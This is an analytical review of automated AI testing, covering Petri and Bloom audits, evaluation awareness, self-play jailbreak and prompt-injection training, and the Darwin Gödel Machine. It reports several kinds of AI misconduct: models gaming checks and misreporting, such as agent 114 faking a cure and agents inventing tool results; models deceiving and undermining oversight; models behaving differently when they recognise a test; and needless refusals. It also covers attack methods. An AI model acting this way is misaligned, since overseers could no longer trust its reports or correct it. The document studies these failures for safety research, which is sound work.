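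This is the most useful result in the paper for anyone deciding how far to trust such a search. GPT-4o's own archive looked broad, with 25 clusters and thousands of attempts, and nothing in it indicated that whole kinds of task were missing. The gaps became visible only when another model wrote the tasks, which is why Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models.

### What it means to find no failures

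One confirmed failure proves that the model can fail in that way, but finding none proves much less. The GPT-4o run stopped because it had used its 5,000 rounds, and about 20% of proposals were still new at the end, compared with an average of 27% over the whole run. Even if the rate had fallen to zero, that might only have meant that the scientist couldn't generate more new tasks. Repeated runs gave similar collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues take as a stable "signature" of the model's capabilities, but runs with the same blind spots would also give similar collections.

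Statistics can put a number on the absence of failures under certain conditions. Suppose a developer fears one particular kind of dangerous answer, and 1,330 tests produce no example of it. If the model gives such an answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

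The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, which is why the formula is called the rule of three. For 1,330 tests, the limit is about 0.23%. Even within that limit, a model that answers a million requests a day could still give about 2,300 dangerous answers daily.

Capability discovery does not justify even the 0.23% limit, because the rule assumes that the tests are independent and drawn in the same proportions as real use. Suppose questions about medicine doses make up 10% of real use, and the model gets 5% of them dangerously wrong. Its overall failure rate is then 0.5%, more than twice the limit. A random sample of 1,330 real requests would contain about 133 dose questions, and the model would have about a 0.1% chance of getting them all right. A search for novelty discards near-copies, so its archive might contain only two dose questions. If the model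 answers each once, it has about a 90% chance of getting both right.

A search that favours odd requests may also overstate how often a model fails, because it can collect many failures that real users would almost never meet. A developer cannot work out a failure rate for real use from the number of failures in an archive, even if that number is zero. To estimate that rate, the developer also has to sample from real use, or from something close to it.

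Scoring errors weaken the limit further. If the judge model detects only half of the failures, 1,330 tests provide no more evidence than 665 would, and the limit doubles to 0.45%.

### Blind spots that the models share

When one model writes, takes and marks a test, its mistakes can go unnoticed. If GPT-4o has learned a false rule about contracts, it may write a question based on that rule, use the same rule to answer it, and mark the answer correct. The mistake then goes into the archive as a capability.

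Something similar may have happened in one of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight. The task was to identify a solid object from its outlines. The front outline was a square of 4 units with a triangle of 3 units on top, which on the natural reading makes the object 7 units tall, but the side outline was only 5 units tall. Although the outlines don't match, GPT-4o described a pyramid, and the task counted as an example of surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

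Using a different model as the scientist helps with only part of this. In the Claude Sonnet 3.5 experiment, the questions became more varied, but GPT-4o still decided which tasks were new and judged the free-form answers. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) aims to improve coverage by having the scientist divide a field into areas and capabilities, then write tasks with reference solutions for each. The judge model that compares the target's answers with these solutions may be the same model as the scientist, in which case it is likely to miss mistakes in the solutions. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses nearly the same instructions for its scientist in a system where the tasks and the models evolve together.

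### Petri and Bloom

Besides testing a model's skills, developers need to know how it tends to behave, for instance whether it will deceive a user when it has something to gain. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool for testing such behavior. A researcher writes a "seed", a few sentences describing a situation and what to look for. An auditor model then plays the user, invents software tools for the target model to call, and makes up their output. If one line of conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back and try another. A judge model scores the finished transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception and self-preservation.

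Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Some models also did something that few people would have written a test for. They tried to report their organisation to outsiders over supposed wrongdoing that the documents described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. They seemed to be responding to narrative patterns more than to any harm.

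Petri relies on people for original ideas, whereas Lu and colleagues wanted to automate that step. Anthropic reported that the models of the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at producing variations on a scenario that a person had written. The two positions can be reconciled, because a puzzle only has to be clear and have an answer, while an audit has to remain believable through a long conversation with an invented company and its files. Models have improved since 2025, so the division of labour may shift. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 seeds, but it still advised people writing new ones to brainstorm, read about real incidents and talk to colleagues.

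Petri also provides some of the best evidence on whether judge models favour models from the same company. Five models took turns as auditor and judge. GPT-5 as judge gave three OpenAI models lower scores for misaligned behaviour than the other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to theirs. Anthropic calls the evidence for this bias slight. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85. Averaging over judges from several companies reduces both the bias and this inconsistency, but it can't remove an error that all of the judges make.

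Petri's scores are useful for comparing models but don't give the frequency of a behaviour, because many of the seeds don't try to elicit it. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool that starts from one behaviour and measures how often it appears. Bloom works in four stages:

1. A model studies the researcher's description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
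2. It writes detailed scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. An agent plays out each scenario with the target model, simulating the user and the tools.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

That share is a rate within Bloom's own scenarios, so the objection about real use applies to it too. Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tool can find a behaviour known to be present. They secretly instructed a model to show one of ten odd traits, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, but when they read the transcripts they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much, so there was no difference to detect. This is a good basic test, but a model told to show a trait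 will probably show it often. The result doesn't establish that Bloom would find a rare behaviour, or one that the model was hiding.

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge against 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had one of 0.75. Rank correlation measures whether two judges put transcripts in the same order, so the 0.86 is not comparable to the F1 of Lu and colleagues. Forty transcripts is a small sample, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes these same two models made.

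A more serious problem is that the results depend on which model plays out the scenarios. With Opus 4.1 in that role, the version with one of the traits scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary version on the ten-point scale, but with GPT-5 the difference was 1 point. Someone who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the trait was barely there, when in fact GPT-5 was bad at bringing it out.

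These tools are now in regular use. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since combined Petri with Bloom and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, partly so that competitors will accept the results as neutral.

### Models that recognise a test

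A model may behave well in an audit only because it has noticed that it is being audited, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. This matters a great deal when testing whether a model would deceive someone, and less for the puzzles of Lu and colleagues, where the model normally has no reason not to try. Early Petri audits often contained signs that they were tests. In one, the messages were dated 2024, so a model trained on later data could tell that the conversation was not live.

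In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a second model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for revision. The researchers also rewrote many seeds with more concrete detail. Together, these changes cut how often Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47%. However, the more realistic scenarios placed the opportunity to misbehave later and among duller material, and some models missed it. A transcript without misbehavior may therefore mean only that the model never noticed the opportunity.

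That 47% covers only cases in which the model put its suspicion into words. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a stricter measure. They showed a judge model an audit and a real conversation side by side and asked which was real. The "realism win rate" is how often the judge picks the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. Ordinary Petri audits of programming work had a win rate of 4.6%, compared with 32.8% when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

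In these audits, the target model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to fix a program that could not pass its test, and the auditor told it not to alter the test. Making the audits more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 engaged in reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task without really doing it. This is mildly reassuring about earlier audits, but Kissane and colleagues call the result preliminary and note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain nobody is testing it.

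Real materials also do little to make a suspicious scenario convincing. In an audit where the model learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent it, adding real materials left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15%, and adding the materials as well raised it to 19%. Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes mistook real conversations for tests, especially when the conversations were harmful or strange. Developers therefore have the most trouble building convincing tests for the situations that worry them most.

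*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a copy of the target model to help improve the audit. Before each move, the auditor drafts four versions of it, the copy criticises them, and the auditor revises each one twice. The copy then picks the version that looks most like real use. The table gives the realism win rates before and after this change.

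| Target model | Ordinary Petri | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even after revision, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 identified the audit more than 90% of the time. This probably overstates the problem, because a model asked to find the fake looks for clues it might ignore during ordinary work. The rate at which a model's output mentions such suspicions unprompted is a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that the win rate is nearer to an upper bound. A given model's true level could be almost anywhere between the two.

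The revised audits also produced different failures. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually, whereas it had refused in the blunter audits. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken. GPT-5.5 scored as less worrying than before, largely because its earlier failures had been drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in contrived situations that the realistic audits no longer created. Unrealistic audits can therefore exaggerate a model's faults as well as hide them.

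Revision is expensive, so Ahlqvist and colleagues tried spending about the same amount on longer audits, with several branches and up to 235 turns instead of 30. The worst branch showed more worrying behaviour than the revised audits, but the most realistic branch reached a win rate of only 18% on Sonnet 4.6, against 28% for revision on the same seeds. They conclude that longer audits are the better way to find misbehaviour in current models, which rarely seem to adjust their behaviour for a test. Realism is worth the money if a developer suspects that a model does adjust its behaviour, or wants to treat a clean audit as evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

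## Self-play between attacking and defending models

Rainbow Teaming's repaired model still failed on 39% of the prompts from a fresh search, and the obvious next step is to keep repairing and searching. Self-play automates this cycle. An attacking model and a defending model compete, and each earns reward when the other fails. Once the defender learns to resist an attack, that attack no longer earns reward, so the attacker has to find another, which the defender then learns to resist. Nobody has to decide in advance how hard the tests should be, because they get harder as the defender improves. Programs for Go and other games became superhuman largely through this kind of competition.

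But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. In safety work a judge model usually decides who won, and the opponents who matter are people who took no part in the training.

### Strategies written by a fixed model

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, do not train any model. A fixed foundation model writes each side's strategy as a short program, sees how well it did, and writes another. They compared four versions of the search:

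- The vanilla version keeps one strategy per side and tries to improve it against the opponent's current one.
- The novelty version keeps an archive for each side and adds any strategy that the model considers new, however badly it plays.
- The quality-diversity version also archives new strategies, but a strategy too similar to a stored one must beat it to take its place.
- The open-loop version, included as a baseline, rewrites the previous strategy without seeing any results.

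The quality-diversity version works like MAP-Elites without the grid, so the user doesn't have to choose the dimensions.

The first test was Car Tag, a chase between a fast pursuer that turns slowly and a slower evader that can turn instantly. GPT-4o wrote 250 strategies for each side, ranging from rules of thumb to elaborate planning algorithms. The best pursuers from every version matched or beat the human-designed ones. The quality-diversity version had the best combined score for quality and variety, but statistical tests did not show that its champions were stronger than those of the other versions. Even the open-loop version produced good pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had already learned such strategies from textbooks and public code, in which case Car Tag is a weak test of what competition adds.

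Gandalf, the second test, is closer to a safety problem. GPT-4o-mini holds a secret password, and the attacker tries to extract it. Level 1 has no protection, and level 2 adds an instruction to keep the password secret. Levels 3 and 4 check the model's replies, levels 5 and 6 check incoming messages, and level 7 combines all four checks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote 300 attackers in each run. For each level, the table gives the win rate of the attackers found for it, as a median over four runs.

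| Version | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty | 100% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Vanilla | 100% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Open-loop | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback clearly helped here, but the archive helped less consistently. No attacker got past level 7 because none could get past levels 3 to 6 at once. The archives contained attackers that specialized in beating each check, but the model never combined them.

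Dharna and colleagues then had the search write new defences. Each defence had to answer some harmless questions correctly, so it could not simply block everything. Within ten rounds, every version of the search had found defences that stopped all 18 strong attackers saved from the first experiment. Dharna and colleagues conclude that self-play would probably fix vulnerabilities as soon as it found them.

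That is too optimistic because the 18 attackers, like Rainbow Teaming's held-out prompts, were all created before the repair. Good defences were also easy to find, since level 7 had already stopped every attacker by combining known checks. Defining and guarding one password is also much easier than defining and preventing harm in general.

### Going round in circles

Continual competition doesn't guarantee continual progress. Suppose there are three attacks and three defences, with these attack success rates:

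| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 0% | 45% | 90% |
| Attack 2 | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Attack 3 | 45% | 90% | 0% |

The defender starts with defence 1, and both sides train only against the latest opponent. The attacker finds attack 2, which succeeds 90% of the time, so the defender switches to defence 2 and the rate drops to zero. The attacker then moves to attack 3, and the defender to defence 3. When the attacker moves to attack 1, the defender goes back to defence 1. Each switch appeared completely successful, but the defender has made no lasting improvement and is again vulnerable to attack 2.

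Suppose the defender stores every attack it has faced. It can also choose among its defences at random, with probabilities set to minimise the success rate of the most effective stored attack.

1. With only attack 2 in the archive, it always uses defence 2. The attacker replies with attack 3, which succeeds 90% of the time.
2. With attacks 2 and 3 stored, it uses defence 2 a third of the time and defence 3 two thirds of the time. Attack 2 now succeeds in ⅔ × 45% = 30% of cases, and attack 3 in ⅓ × 90% = 30%. But attack 1 succeeds in ⅓ × 45% + ⅔ × 90% = 75%, so the attacker switches to it.
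3. With all three stored, it uses each defence a third of the time. Every attack succeeds in (0% + 45% + 90%) ÷ 3 = 45% of cases, and the attacker cannot gain by switching.

The success rate of the attacker's best reply falls from 90% to 75% to 45%, and the cycle ends. A rate of 45% is still poor for the defender, but it is the lowest possible with these three defences. To lower it further, the defender needs a new defence, perhaps one that combines the old ones, as Gandalf's level 7 does.

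The vanilla version of Foundation Model Self-Play has the same weakness as the first defender, because it responds to a single opponent. The best evidence on forgetting in language models trained against each other comes from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI built mainly to find prompt injections, which are hostile instructions placed in something an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. In a smaller experiment with the same training method, the researchers saved attackers and defenders at different stages of training and matched them against one another. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, old or new, so they showed little sign of forgetting.

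A variety of opponents also seems to matter. When Wallace and colleagues ran self-play with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5, which serve much the same purpose as an archive. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) combines self-play with experience replay, which means training again on stored examples from earlier rounds.

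### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use a single model as both attacker and defender. Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to make outputs that earned high rewards more likely. A round of their method, Self-RedTeam, goes as follows:

1. Take a seed prompt. Half the seeds ask for something harmful, and half only resemble such requests.
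2. As attacker, the model rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
3. As defender, the same model responds without seeing the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A judge model labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the defender refused.
5. The training algorithm updates the model using the rewards for both roles.

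The defender gains reward for a harmless response and loses it for a harmful one. It also gains reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses it for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. The attacker's outcome reward is the negative of the defender's. The attacker can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything. Smaller rewards encourage both roles to follow the required format and the attacker to keep the seed's original intent.

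The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model that had already received ordinary safety training. The middle column shows a version trained the same way but on fixed attacks. Both the self-play and fixed-attack versions were also trained on ordinary conversation, because training on the game alone made the model's answers noticeably worse.

| Measure | Original | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
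|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful responses, DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |
| Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On three of the four sets of disguised prompts, self-play reduced harmful responses more than training on fixed attacks did, and the two methods were about equal on the fourth. The improvement of up to 95% that Liu and colleagues report is less impressive than it sounds, because cuts of that size occurred on plain harmful requests, which the models already usually refused. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful responses to these requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, but its rate on disguised requests from WildJailbreak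 was still 21% after training.

The experiment also supports the idea that an attacker uses more varied tactics when the defender keeps changing. An attacker trained against an unchanging defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% in self-play. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) adds evidence that stronger attackers produce stronger defenders. A 7-billion-parameter model became more robust when it trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against one of its own size. If that holds generally, using one model for both roles saves compute but leaves the defender less robust than training against a larger attacker would.

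### The equilibrium argument

Liu and colleagues support their method with a proof about the Nash equilibrium of the game, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Let a response score −1 if it is unsafe and 0 or more if it is safe. The defender wants a high average score and the attacker a low one. The theorem states that an equilibrium defender responds safely to every prompt:

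1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the score at equilibrium is −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would score at least 0, because a refusal is safe.
4. The defender could therefore improve by switching to refusal, so the pair was not an equilibrium after all.

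The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. One is that training reaches the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not guarantee this, and in the cycle above, each side keeps giving its best reply without the game ever reaching equilibrium.

Second, "every prompt" means only the prompts that an attacker in the game can send. In Self-RedTeam, the attacker writes one text message based on a seed, so the theorem doesn't cover long conversations, images or documents that an agent opens. Even among single text messages, the defender in practice gets little training on the kinds of prompts that the attacker rarely tries.

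Third, a response counts as "safe" if the judge model scores it as safe. If the judge scores a certain kind of harmful answer as safe, an equilibrium defender can give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues found that safety also improved according to judges that were not used in training. This is good evidence against simple objective hacking, though different judge models can make the same mistakes.

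The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful defender, because a defender that refuses everything gives no unsafe responses and so satisfies the theorem's conclusion. Liu and colleagues therefore restrict the game to defenders that don't refuse harmless requests, and they say that the theorem still applies. However, step 3 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the restriction excludes. The step would work with a defender that refuses exactly the harmful requests, but then the proof has to assume that the model can perfectly tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is most of the problem that the training is supposed to solve.

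### Attackers from outside the game

The proof can't guarantee safety in practice, so it is important to test a trained defender against attackers it didn't train against. Liu and colleagues tried three existing attack methods that adapt to the target model. On Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR fell from 22% to 11%, and that of AutoDAN, which evolves its prompts, fell from 17% to 10.5%. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. That test used 50 harmful behaviours, so the number of successful attacks fell from 38 to 33. The smallest Qwen model improved more against X-Teaming, from 88% to 62%, but in general the defence carried over less well to multi-turn conversations, which the training game did not include.

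OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, is a much larger test. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a main GPT-5 model, then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a recreated red-teaming contest against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human contestants. After practising on a simulation, it also got a live AI-run vending machine to change prices and cancel a customer's order.

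Less than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios succeeded. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the figure at 3.8% and notes that many attacks would still get through if someone made hundreds or thousands of attempts. The size of the improvement can't be measured by comparing this figure with the 84%, which is a share of scenarios rather than attempts. More importantly, GPT-Red supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 had trained on, so it is not an outside attacker here.

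For tests that differed more from the training, Wallace and colleagues held back the stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, one dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) reports that more than 90% of some of the strongest attacks worked on GPT-5, released in August 2025, and fewer than 23% on GPT-5.6. So much of the robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks and tasks, but not all of it.

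GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack from the original human contest. One attack appeared to succeed, but only because of a grading mistake. But the contestants wrote those attacks against earlier models, so a better test would let skilled people attack GPT-5.6 itself. MIT Technology Review reports that people can still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and that GPT-Red is weak at attacks involving images or back-and-forth conversation. OpenAI now gives GPT-Red some attacks devised by people and asks it to find variations.

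Comparing GPT-5.6 with older models can't isolate the effect of self-play, because much else changed between them. The smaller experiments by Wallace and colleagues are better evidence. In those experiments, defenders improved faster and ended up more robust on held-out tests when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against fixed attackers.

### Needless refusals

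Self-RedTeam causes far fewer needless refusals than at least one other safety-training method. In tests by Liu and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, the other method nearly eliminated harmful responses, but it also cut the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. With Self-RedTeam, that share rose slightly from 92.4% to 94.9%.

Training also made the models refuse more harmless requests that look suspicious. Llama's refusal rate for these rose from 1.6% to 6.4%, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.8% to 3.1%. The private reasoning step helped limit this increase. Without it, the trained Llama model refused 47% of such requests.

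How much this matters depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose Llama receives 10,000 suspicious-looking requests, of which 100 are harmful. Based on the WildJailbreak figures, self-play reduces harmful responses from about 68 to 21 but adds about 475 needless refusals. Roughly ten additional harmless requests are refused for each harmful response prevented, which might be acceptable for questions about weapons but not for mild insults.

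OpenAI says GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and its extra robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but it gives no refusal rates. Prompt-injection training can also cause another kind of needless refusal, where an agent ignores instructions the user wanted it to follow, such as the steps in a colleague's email. Without rates for both kinds of needless refusal, outsiders can't make the same calculation for GPT-5.6.

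## The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying agent set to cure its own fault

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that changes itself by editing its own code, whereas in self-play a fixed training algorithm changes the models. Zhang and colleagues built it mainly to get better at programming, but in one experiment they had it try to fix a fault in which it sometimes reported using a tool when it had not. That experiment is a small but direct test of whether a self-improving system can make itself safer.

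### How the agent rewrites itself

The search starts with one simple agent, which consists of a foundation model and a short Python program around it. The program gives the model two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. Choose a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has.
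2. Give the logs of the parent's failed attempts to a separate model, OpenAI's o1. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a programming task.
3. Have the parent carry out this task on its own code. The result is the child.
4. Test the child on ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. In the main experiment, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents goes on to another 140.
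5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. Otherwise discard it.

The rule in step 1 gives each agent a weight, and its chance of selection is its share of the total:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

For an archive of three agents, the rule works out as follows:

| Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
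|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.27 × 1 = 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.047 | 11% |

The second agent is the most likely to be chosen as a parent, although it isn't the best, because the search has not built on it yet. Even the weakest agent has some chance of being chosen. This matters because a change that lowers an agent's score may still lead to a better agent later. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

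Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a modified copy of the agent only has to keep working, and its test score then determines how often the search builds on it. The foundation model and the outer search (the rules for selection, testing and the archive) stay fixed.

### What 80 iterations achieved

The main experiment used SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Over 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the difference probably comes from selection, because the agent that does best on a set of tasks is usually a little lucky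 on them. The SWE-bench score has no such correction, so it may be somewhat too high.

Most of the changes were sensible engineering. One agent gained a tool that replaces a chosen passage instead of rewriting the whole file. Another learned to reject its own solution and try again if the solution changed only the test files. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

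These results come from models from 2024 and early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) did the editing in both experiments and also the SWE-bench tasks, while o3-mini did the Polyglot tasks. The best SWE-bench agent improved further with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scoring 59.5% compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, scoring only about one percentage point higher than the starting agent with either of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need less elaborate scaffolds on such benchmarks, so the same search might produce smaller gains today.

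In the SWE-bench experiment, o1 saw the benchmark's private tests when it wrote its proposals, so answers could have leaked into an agent's code and inflated its score. The researchers read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The best agent from that experiment also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot, and memorised SWE-bench answers would not explain that score.

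The researchers also ran versions with one part removed or changed. The table gives each version's best score and, for SWE-bench, the share of new agents that could still edit code.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks | Could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
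| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not reported |

The archive made the biggest difference. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where improved agents do the editing, accounts for only part of the 30-point gain on SWE-bench. When the starting agent made every edit, the score still rose by 19 points.

The comparison is also uneven in cost. One SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the first two reduced versions cost about $10,000. Some of the advantage might disappear at equal cost. Three Polyglot runs of the full system gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%, so at least that result did not come from a single lucky run.

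### An agent that invents its test results

The fault appeared when Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) had to read a very long history of earlier steps. The model sometimes typed out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it reported that six tests of a database feature had passed in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. It also explained what each test had supposedly verified and gave a plausible reason for their speed.

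Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the invented text does lasting damage because it becomes part of the history that the agent reads, so the agent later treats its code as having passed the tests. An agent that edits its own code in this state can't rely on its own checks.

To see whether the system could cure the fault, Zhang and colleagues replaced the programming score with a score for avoiding it. They ran 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, leaving the other settings as they were. Each task could earn up to two points:

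- The first point was for a record in which an automatic check found no invented tool use.
- The second was for using real tools in every call to the model, and counted only if the agent had earned the first.

An agent's final score was its average over the three tasks. Without the second point, an agent could presumably have scored well by not using tools at all. The researchers hid the code of the automatic check while the agents edited themselves, because objective hacking was more common when the agents could see it.

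Agent 114 got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two changes to the starting agent. Agent 96 came second with 1.67. But agent 114's latest change raised its score without curing the fault, which violated an explicit instruction. The researchers discovered this by reading the code changes in the agent's lineage, the recorded chain of versions it descends from. Sakana AI says that such false successes occurred in some cases and that the fault was really cured in many, but neither account gives a rate.

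Agent 96 was the best honest solution. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use so that the program could check whether a tool had run. Later versions tried various remedies, such as deleting a reported tool use from the model's text when no tool had run. This helps because the agent no longer builds on an invented result. However, the foundation model is as likely to invent tool use as before, and the new code removes only some of its inventions.

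Agent 96's average of 1.67 means that each of its three tasks scored at least 1, since no task can score more than 2. By the stated scoring rule, the check therefore found no invented tool use in any of them, and the agent lost points because the model sometimes made no tool call. A model can answer honestly without a tool, so this part of the score can penalise honest behaviour, and agent 96 may have scored below the false cure without doing anything wrong.

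However, three tasks are too few to show that the fault has gone. Zhang and colleagues argue that three are enough because a fault that occurs in one task will probably occur in others. But even an agent that made up tool use in 63% of tasks would have a 5% chance of showing no fault on three independent ones. Testing many agents makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. If 150 agents each had the fault in half of all tasks, about 19 would pass all three.

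### When a perfect score is false

Choosing the highest scorer can go wrong even when the check makes no random errors. Suppose a search makes 1,000 changes to an agent with some fault. 5% of the changes cure it and 2% merely hide it, and both kinds get full marks. In a second search, for a fault that is harder to cure, only 1% of changes cure it. (These figures are invented.)

| | 5% of changes cure | 1% of changes cure |
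|---|---|---|
| Real cures | 50 | 10 |
| Hidden faults | 20 | 20 |
| Total with full marks | 70 | 30 |
| Share of top scorers that are false | 20 ÷ 70 = 2 in 7 | 20 ÷ 30 = 2 in 3 |

The check and the number of changes that fool it are the same in both columns. But where the real task is harder, a perfect score is much less likely to mean that the fault was cured. This is a problem for safety work, where the most important faults may be very hard to cure but no harder to hide. A longer search doesn't help, because it increases real and false cures in the same proportion.

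Reviewing the top scorers helps. Suppose people read the code changes, catch 90% of the false cures and reject no real ones. Two false cures then remain in each column, making up 2 of 52 survivors (4%) in the first search and 2 of 12 (17%) in the second. To get the second figure below 5%, the reviewers would have to catch more than 97% of the false cures. A second automatic check could catch some of them for the reviewers, provided it doesn't miss the same ones as the first.

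### Isolation, time limits and recorded lineage

As a precaution in all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and set a strict time limit on each run. The agents could change only their own Python code. The researchers also monitored the agents and kept every change in the archive, so they could go back to an earlier version. They report no harmful or malicious behaviour.

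Isolation and time limits contain the damage a bad agent can do during the experiment. They don't show whether an agent is good, and agent 114 did not need to escape the sandbox or use extra time to get its false score. If someone later used such an agent outside the sandbox, it would still have the hidden fault.

Reviewers caught the false cure through the agent's recorded lineage. To vet an agent, a reviewer needs to read only the changes that led to it, which for agent 114 meant two changes. The work therefore depends on the length of the lineage rather than the size of the archive. The lineage also showed where the score had jumped, so the reviewers knew where to look.

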